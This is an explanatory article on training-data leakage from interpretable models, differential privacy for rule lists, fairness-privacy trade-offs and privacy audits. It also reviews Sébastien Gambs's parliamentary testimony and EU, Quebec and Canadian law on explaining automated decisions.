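This example has the same structure as one in the paper, but the attribute names are invented. A lender trains a decision tree on four people and records each person's age band (six options), sex (two) and education (three levels, the highest being a degree). That makes 36 combinations, or 5.17 bits per person. The tree accepts anyone with a degree. It also accepts people without a degree if they are in one of the two oldest age bands, and it rejects everyone else.

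| Branch | Training examples | Combinations left | Bits per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 6 × 2 × 1 = 12 | 3.58 |
| No degree, two oldest bands | 1 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 3.00 |
| No degree, four younger bands | 2 | 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 | 4.00 |

The uncertainty about the four people is now 3.58 + 3.00 + 4.00 + 4.00 = 14.58 bits, down from 20.68, so 0.71 of the original uncertainty remains. Publishing the tree removed the other 29%. The tree has no split on sex and reveals nothing about it.

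Rule lists are harder to handle because a person caught by one rule is also known not to match any earlier rule. If the first rule catches everyone who is both young and single, a person caught later can be young or single but not both. This doesn't settle either attribute, so the 2012 method, which treated each attribute separately, couldn't account for it. Ferry and colleagues instead count the combinations of attributes each person could have. They also show that a rule list generally encodes more about its training data than a tree of the same size.

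In their experiments on Adult Income, lists of at most ten rules removed about 5% of the uncertainty about the least exposed people and more than 40% for the most exposed. Simple arithmetic gives similar figures. The data had 24 yes-or-no features, and each rule tested one of them. A list reveals the most about people whom the early rules don't fit, because it gives away one feature in 24, or 4%, for someone caught by the first rule and ten, or 42%, for someone who reaches the tenth.

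The researchers also compared rule lists from CORELS, the exact search that LaundryML modified, with lists from a quicker "greedy" method that picks the best-looking rule at each step. At equal accuracy, the CORELS lists leaked less, because the greedy method adds unnecessary rules.

The attacker gets partly filled rows and would need other information to connect a row to a person. But the measure may understate the risk, because it treats every remaining combination as equally likely, while a real attacker would know that some are rare or impossible. Bigger models can reveal much more. In 2024, Ferry and three colleagues other than Gambs showed that the structure of a random forest can reveal its entire training set. People usually call a random forest a black box, so being hard to read doesn't protect a model's training data from someone who has the model.

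### Differential privacy and what it costs

The standard defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only by one person's record. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

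The method must be random, or every probability would be 0 or 1. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is about 22,000. The term $\delta$ is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails altogether, so it must be tiny.

*Smooth Sensitivity for Learning Differentially-Private yet Accurate Rule Lists* (Ly, Ferry and colleagues, 2024), which Gambs also co-wrote, applies this to rule lists. The program builds a list one rule at a time, scoring each candidate rule with Gini impurity, a standard measure of how well the rule separates the two outcomes. To protect individuals, it adds random noise to the scores and to the published counts.

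The noise must be large enough to hide the largest change one person could make to a score. Across all possible datasets, that change is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and noise of that size drowns out the differences between rules. But one person has that much influence only when almost nobody is left to classify. With $n$ people left, the largest possible change is $2n/(n+1)^2$, which is about 0.002 for 1,000 people. The program can't use this smaller number directly, because the amount of noise would then depend on the data and could itself reveal information about someone. Instead, it uses the "smooth sensitivity", a somewhat larger number that changes only gradually as people join or leave the dataset.

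This is what the protection cost in accuracy at $\varepsilon = 10$:

| Dataset | People | Ordinary rule list | Private rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| COMPAS | 6,150 | 66.0% | 65.8% |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | 79.8% | 79.5% |

On the two larger datasets the loss of accuracy is trivial, but $\varepsilon = 10$ is a weak privacy guarantee, and Ly and colleagues give 1 as a reasonable value. In a separate comparison at $\varepsilon = 1$, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 78.7%, which is better evidence that the method works. On German Credit the loss is serious, because the private rule list is right less often than a lender who accepted everybody. Such a lender would be right 70% of the time, since 700 of the 1,000 people in the dataset are good risks.

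The benefit is hard to see in practice because the ordinary lists were already difficult to attack. The researchers tried several methods of guessing who was in the training data and had little success, probably because a list of five rules can give only a few different outputs. On German Credit, they estimated that the best possible attack would be right 52.4% of the time against the ordinary list and 51.6% against the private one, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is compatible with the reconstruction results, because a list can reveal that someone in the training data was over 45 with no prior offences, but that description also fits many people outside it.

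Noise also changes which features matter most in the readable model. On Adult Income, an average of only 54% of the seven most important features in the ordinary list were also among the top seven in the private one at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 68% at $\varepsilon = 10$. The apparent reasons for the decisions can therefore change considerably even when accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

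### Fairness, interpretability and privacy

Each of these aims affects the others. *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on all three pairs of aims, mostly up to early 2024. Gambs is a co-author, but most of the results the survey covers are other people's.

The sharpest conflict is between fairness and privacy. No training method can satisfy differential privacy with $\delta = 0$ and also guarantee a fair model, unless it only ever produces models that treat everyone identically. To see why, suppose a method has a nonzero chance of producing a certain model from one dataset. Changing one record at a time can turn that dataset into any other, and differential privacy keeps that chance above zero at each step. The method could therefore produce the same model from every dataset, including one on which the model is unfair.

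This rules out only a strict guarantee, so a useful compromise is still possible. Some methods are private and approximately fair with high probability, and the fairness lost to privacy shrinks as the training set grows. When a fixed number of places go to the candidates with the best scores, a private method of random selection can even make the choice fairer under some conditions.

Fairness and interpretability conflict because a simple model has to treat different people alike. Studies in the survey show that strict limits on a model's size can harm minority groups most. But people can also spot a discriminatory rule more easily in a model they can read, as long as that model makes the decisions and isn't a fairwashed surrogate.

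Some tools explain a decision by showing the training examples that influenced it most, which reveals real people's records. One attack in *Taming the Triangle* used such explanations to retrieve most of a training set when the records had many features. Outliers and members of minority groups were at greater risk of exposure because they were more likely to appear in explanations. A model that has learned quirks of individual records is also a privacy problem, but its developers can notice this more easily if the model is readable.

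### Auditing without exposing people

Privacy can also make auditing harder. In 2019, users and journalists complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men with similar finances. The algorithm did not use gender as an input, and *Taming the Triangle* points out that the omission made possible bias harder to investigate, since other attributes can stand in for gender.

*P2NIA* (2025), by Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite, Gambs and colleagues, proposes a way for a platform to cooperate with an auditor without exposing its users. In an ordinary audit, the platform must maintain an interface that answers the auditor's queries, and the auditor must guess what its real users are like. In *P2NIA*, the auditor assesses fairness from synthetic or local data instead of sending a long series of queries. Like *Confidential-PROFITT*, it depends on the company providing honest data, so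 it protects users better than it protects the auditor from being misled.

*PANORAMIA* (2024), by Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues including Gambs, presents a privacy audit that measures how much a trained model reveals about who was in its training data. The usual tests need either many retrained copies of the model or records from comparable people who were not in the data. *PANORAMIA* generates artificial records to use in place of those people's records.

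Artificial records may look different from real ones, which would make the test too easy. The method therefore trains two classifiers to tell them apart. One is given only the records, and the other is also given the model's behavior on them. The method measures the leak by how much better the second classifier performs than the first. A large improvement is evidence of a leak, but a small one may only mean that the attack was weak.

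### The person who gets the explanation

Oksuz and colleagues ask that research on explanations make the same kind of comparison, between an attacker who has the explanation and an otherwise identical one who does not. Many studies instead change several things at once. One attack used explanations to guess who was in the training data, but a version of it without explanations also did much better than older methods.

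Their review of work up to August 2026 finds no type of explanation that is always unsafe and no defence that always works. Adding simple noise to image explanations changed the success of one copying attack by at most 0.65 percentage points. Adding differential privacy to counterfactuals worked better, reducing copying towards the level attackers reach without counterfactuals.

Training with differential privacy does not protect the people whose decisions the company explains. SHAP, for example, reports how much each feature contributed to a decision. Suppose a model adds two points for every year of age above an average of 40. Anyone who knows this and sees that age contributed ten points can work out that the person is 45. Toma and Kikuchi showed that such a reconstruction can be exact for linear models. Luo and colleagues attacked commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They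 submitted their own records to learn how explanations related to inputs, then inferred other customers' private data from their explanation reports.

An attacker who gets hold of the report doesn't have to break into the model, and the victim need not have been in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues therefore want companies to treat explanation reports as sensitive data and limit who can see them and how long they are kept. Most of the evidence so far comes from tables and images, and few studies have tested attacks through language models' explanations.

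## What has Gambs argued in public, and what does the law require of an explanation?

On 30 November 2023, Gambs raised concerns from his research with Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. The committee was studying Bill C-27, which would have replaced the federal privacy law for businesses and created a separate Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. He appeared as an individual and gave his opening statement in French. The quotations from it below come from the official translation in the committee's *Evidence* (2023).

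### What he asked Parliament for

Gambs wanted people affected by a high-impact AI system to receive a clear account of the data collected, the result and its effect on them because, he argued, people can't challenge a decision they don't understand. He also wanted them to be able to reach a human who could have the decision reviewed, and said the bill lacked this.

Human review would help even when the explanation is false. A fairwashed explanation gives people the wrong grounds for a complaint, but a reviewer who looks at the case afresh may still correct the decision. But the reviewer would need to see more than the explanation.

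He then warned the committee about fairwashing, which does not always require a forged explanation. Because fairness has many definitions, a company accused of discrimination can answer that its critics used the wrong one. He said such disputes between companies and researchers had already happened.

The invented lender from earlier, which accepts 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B, could use this defence. Suppose that 50 people in group A and 25 in group B would repay a loan, and that everyone the lender accepts is among them. The fairness gap is 20 percentage points. But the lender accepts 80% of the people who would repay in each group, so a measure based only on those people shows no gap. Both figures are correct, and the lender can choose which to publish.

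Gambs proposed standards for each field that would fix the fairness measure and the form of explanation in advance. Medicine and banking would need different ones. He thought these standards didn't have to be in the legislation and could follow later.

This would stop a company from choosing its measure after the fact. It would do less about forged explanations, which he said are easy to produce and can seem realistic even though they "in no way reflect everything the 'black box' does". Some fairwashed explanations would meet even a standard that required 90% fidelity.

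His other requests concerned personal data. He told the committee that a trained model in effect summarises the data it learned from, which the bill didn't seem to address. He therefore wanted privacy assessments to take account of the best current attacks, including those that reconstruct training data. He also doubted the bill's distinction between anonymised data, which nobody can ever trace back to a person, and de-identified data, which someone might. He said the definitions needed clarifying because no method of anonymising data is perfect.

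Gambs also spoke about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind tools such as ChatGPT. Developers often build on models trained on personal data of unknown origin. The maker of a foundation model can't foresee everything people will do with it, so Gambs wanted the law to distinguish between the maker and whoever puts the model to a particular use. Neither his testimony nor the later report section he helped oversee discusses catastrophic risk from AI or a pause in its development.

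### How members and other witnesses responded

Much of the questioning concerned who should enforce the law. Under C-27, the Privacy Commissioner could recommend fines, but only a new tribunal could impose them. Brian Masse, a New Democrat, asked the witnesses to choose between this model and a stronger Commissioner. Gambs chose a stronger Commissioner and thought the office should add expertise in explainability and fairness.

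Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal, asked whether several regulators should instead share oversight of AI. Gambs preferred one body that could audit companies for privacy, fairness and explainability together. An engineer has to build all three into the same model, he said, and because they affect one another, "you cannot do them separately". His research supports the technical part of this argument. For example, the noise that protected the private rule lists also changed which features seemed to matter. But the research doesn't show that one regulator works better than several that cooperate, which is a question about institutions.

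Sehl Mellouli of Université Laval asked how anyone can tell whether a harmful decision is biased or an ordinary error, since a system that is right 97% of the time is wrong 3% of the time. He suggested that if a system seriously affects barely 1% of 100,000 people, this may fall within the error one has to allow it. That tolerance would be risky if the errors fell mainly on one group, because those 1,000 people could be half of a minority of 2,000. Comparing error rates between groups can reveal such a pattern, which a single decision can't show.

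Mellouli also doubted that audits could establish what data a company had used, because the company could show an auditor a complete manual on how it anonymises data and still train its model on other data. But he warned that very tight controls on data would slow development and make Canadian companies less competitive. The committee's chair agreed that the two interests needed balancing.

Radio-Canada had reported the day before that federal departments were using spying equipment to extract data, apparently without the required privacy assessments. Gambs called the risks enormous and asked for legal limits and judicial control, with strict exceptions for national security. He also wanted privacy law to cover political parties, as it does in France, where he comes from.

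### Transparency as a starting point

Gambs had made part of the same argument five years earlier, in a position paper he presented at a security conference in Montreal in November 2018. In *Privacy and Ethical Challenges in Big Data*, Gambs (2018) argued that without transparency, people lose control of their data and can't question an algorithm's decisions. But he called transparency "only a prerequisite" for finding biases and perhaps correcting them. The published version cites the fairwashing experiments, which support his caution.

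He later led a project on whether privacy and other ethical aims can always advance together or whether progress on one sometimes sets back another. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy and ethics* lists the project among the research the office has funded, and notes that the opinions are the authors' own. Gambs went on to recommend giving the office, which had funded his work, more power. The team combined computer science, law and ethics. Gambs records in *Privacy and ethics* that its results included the work on copying models from their counterfactuals and the 2021 fairwashing paper. He covered the same tensions in a lecture announced in Aalto University's *Guest Lecture*.

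Gambs's most recent statement on regulation is in a report by Obvia, a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI. He oversaw its section on law and cybersecurity with Vincent Gautrais and Anne-Sophie Hulin. The report, *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), describes a shift from binding rules towards guidelines and paperwork. Laws refer to technical standards, which in turn refer to companies' internal documents, so complying with the law can amount to a company documenting its own efforts.

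The section repeats the warning that where rules are vague, companies can pick the fairness measure or form of explanation that suits them. It adds that companies can similarly cite their privacy-protecting technology to justify collecting new data or running ethically doubtful applications. It also says that makers of high-risk systems will have to prove to outside auditors that they have dealt with these issues, without exposing customers' data or trade secrets. Gambs worked on cryptographic proofs of fairness that address this problem.

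The report is more critical of standards than Gambs was in 2023, faulting the bodies that write them for opacity, unrepresentative membership and charging for access to the standards. The two positions are compatible, but these problems make his earlier proposal harder to carry out. If companies dominate the committee that chooses the fairness measure, they can choose one that suits them for the whole industry.

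### European law after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

According to the 2019 fairwashing paper, the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, has a loophole because it requires explanations without defining a valid one. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. A non-binding recital also mentions a right to an explanation. An earlier ruling about credit scoring had left the extent of the right to information open, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

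On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, clarified what the law requires of an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her.

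The information she received, including a score, indicated very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that the information was false, and pointed out that the right would be useless if companies could give incorrect information. The case is a real example of an explanation that seems not to describe how a decision was made, though it isn't about discrimination between groups, and the judgment doesn't establish that Dun & Bradstreet meant to mislead her.

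The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough. The company also can't refuse to give an explanation on the grounds that the process is complicated.

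A surrogate model that reproduces the black-box model's decisions but not its reasons would therefore not satisfy the rule. The 2019 rule list for Adult Income, which left out sex, clearly fails, because it would mislead readers about which data the black-box model used. A surrogate model built honestly might still be acceptable, since a concise explanation has to simplify. The Court set no minimum fidelity and didn't say when a simplification becomes a misstatement.

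The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by running its real model, so this kind of explanation doesn't need a surrogate model. But it can still mislead by omission. Suppose a lender requires an income of €42,000 from women and €38,000 from men. It can truthfully tell a woman who earns €40,000 that she would have been accepted on €42,000, without telling her that she would also have been accepted if she were a man. The lender's duty to make clear which data it used should oblige it to mention sex, but if it doesn't, she may not know that anything is missing.

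An expert appointed in Vienna had said that to check an explanation, CK would need the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after her own. Disclosing those scores would expose other people's data, and Dun & Bradstreet claimed the method as a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company with such objections must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

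This lets someone other than the company compare the explanation with the real process, which the auditor in the fairwashing papers can't do because they see only the model's answers. The Vienna court had asked whether the person must receive enough information to check the explanation personally, but the Court did not say that they must. Enforcement can also be slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to have that decision enforced.

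The EU's AI Act of 2024, which takes effect in stages, adds another right in Article 86. It covers significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision. Whoever uses the system must explain its role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A false account of those elements would breach this duty. But a bank could describe the system's role accurately ("it produced a score, and our officer followed it") without saying much about how the model reached the score. If the bank bought the model, it may know only the supplier's explanation.

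### Quebec and federal Canada

Quebec's Law 25 is more specific about what an explanation should contain. When a business makes a decision entirely by automated means, it must say so. On request, it must also disclose the personal information it used and the reasons, main factors and parameters that led to the decision. An explanation from a surrogate model doesn't meet this requirement if it lists other factors, because those factors didn't lead to the decision. As in Europe, the law requires a true explanation but sets no technical test of whether it is true.

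The person can also put their case to an employee able to review the decision. Sara Eve Levac, a lawyer for the consumer group Option consommateurs, asked the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology to add the same right to C-27. She pointed to people who had been refused credit because of errors in their information. Quebec's regulator can impose fines directly, but Obvia reports that few small and medium-sized businesses comply with the law.

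None of the federal changes Gambs asked for became law through C-27. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, leaving Canada without a broad federal law on AI, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. The privacy law that C-27 would have replaced is more than 25 years old and, according to the Government of Canada (2026), dates from "before algorithmic decision making".

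The government introduced a successor, Bill C-36, on 15 June 2026. It has no separate AI act but contains rules on automated decisions. According to Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm*, businesses would have to publish a general account of how they use automated systems and, on request, explain a decision to the person affected. The rules would apply to systems that assist human judgment as well as those that replace it, so they would cover decisions that Quebec's law leaves out.

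C-36 also drops the tribunal. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* describes a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, with appeals to the Federal Court. This is closer to the single regulator Gambs wanted, though he proposed building on the existing Commissioner's office. In late July 2026, the bill was at second reading in the House of Commons and no committee had examined it (Parliament of Canada, *C-36*, 2026).

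C-36 is less clear than European or Quebec law on whether a surrogate model would be enough. According to Blakes' summary, a company must explain the "prediction, recommendation or decision", and the summary doesn't mention the procedure the company actually applied. A company could argue that a readable rule that gives the same answer explains that answer. The obvious reply is that a rule the model never used doesn't explain why someone was refused, but a regulator or court might have to decide.
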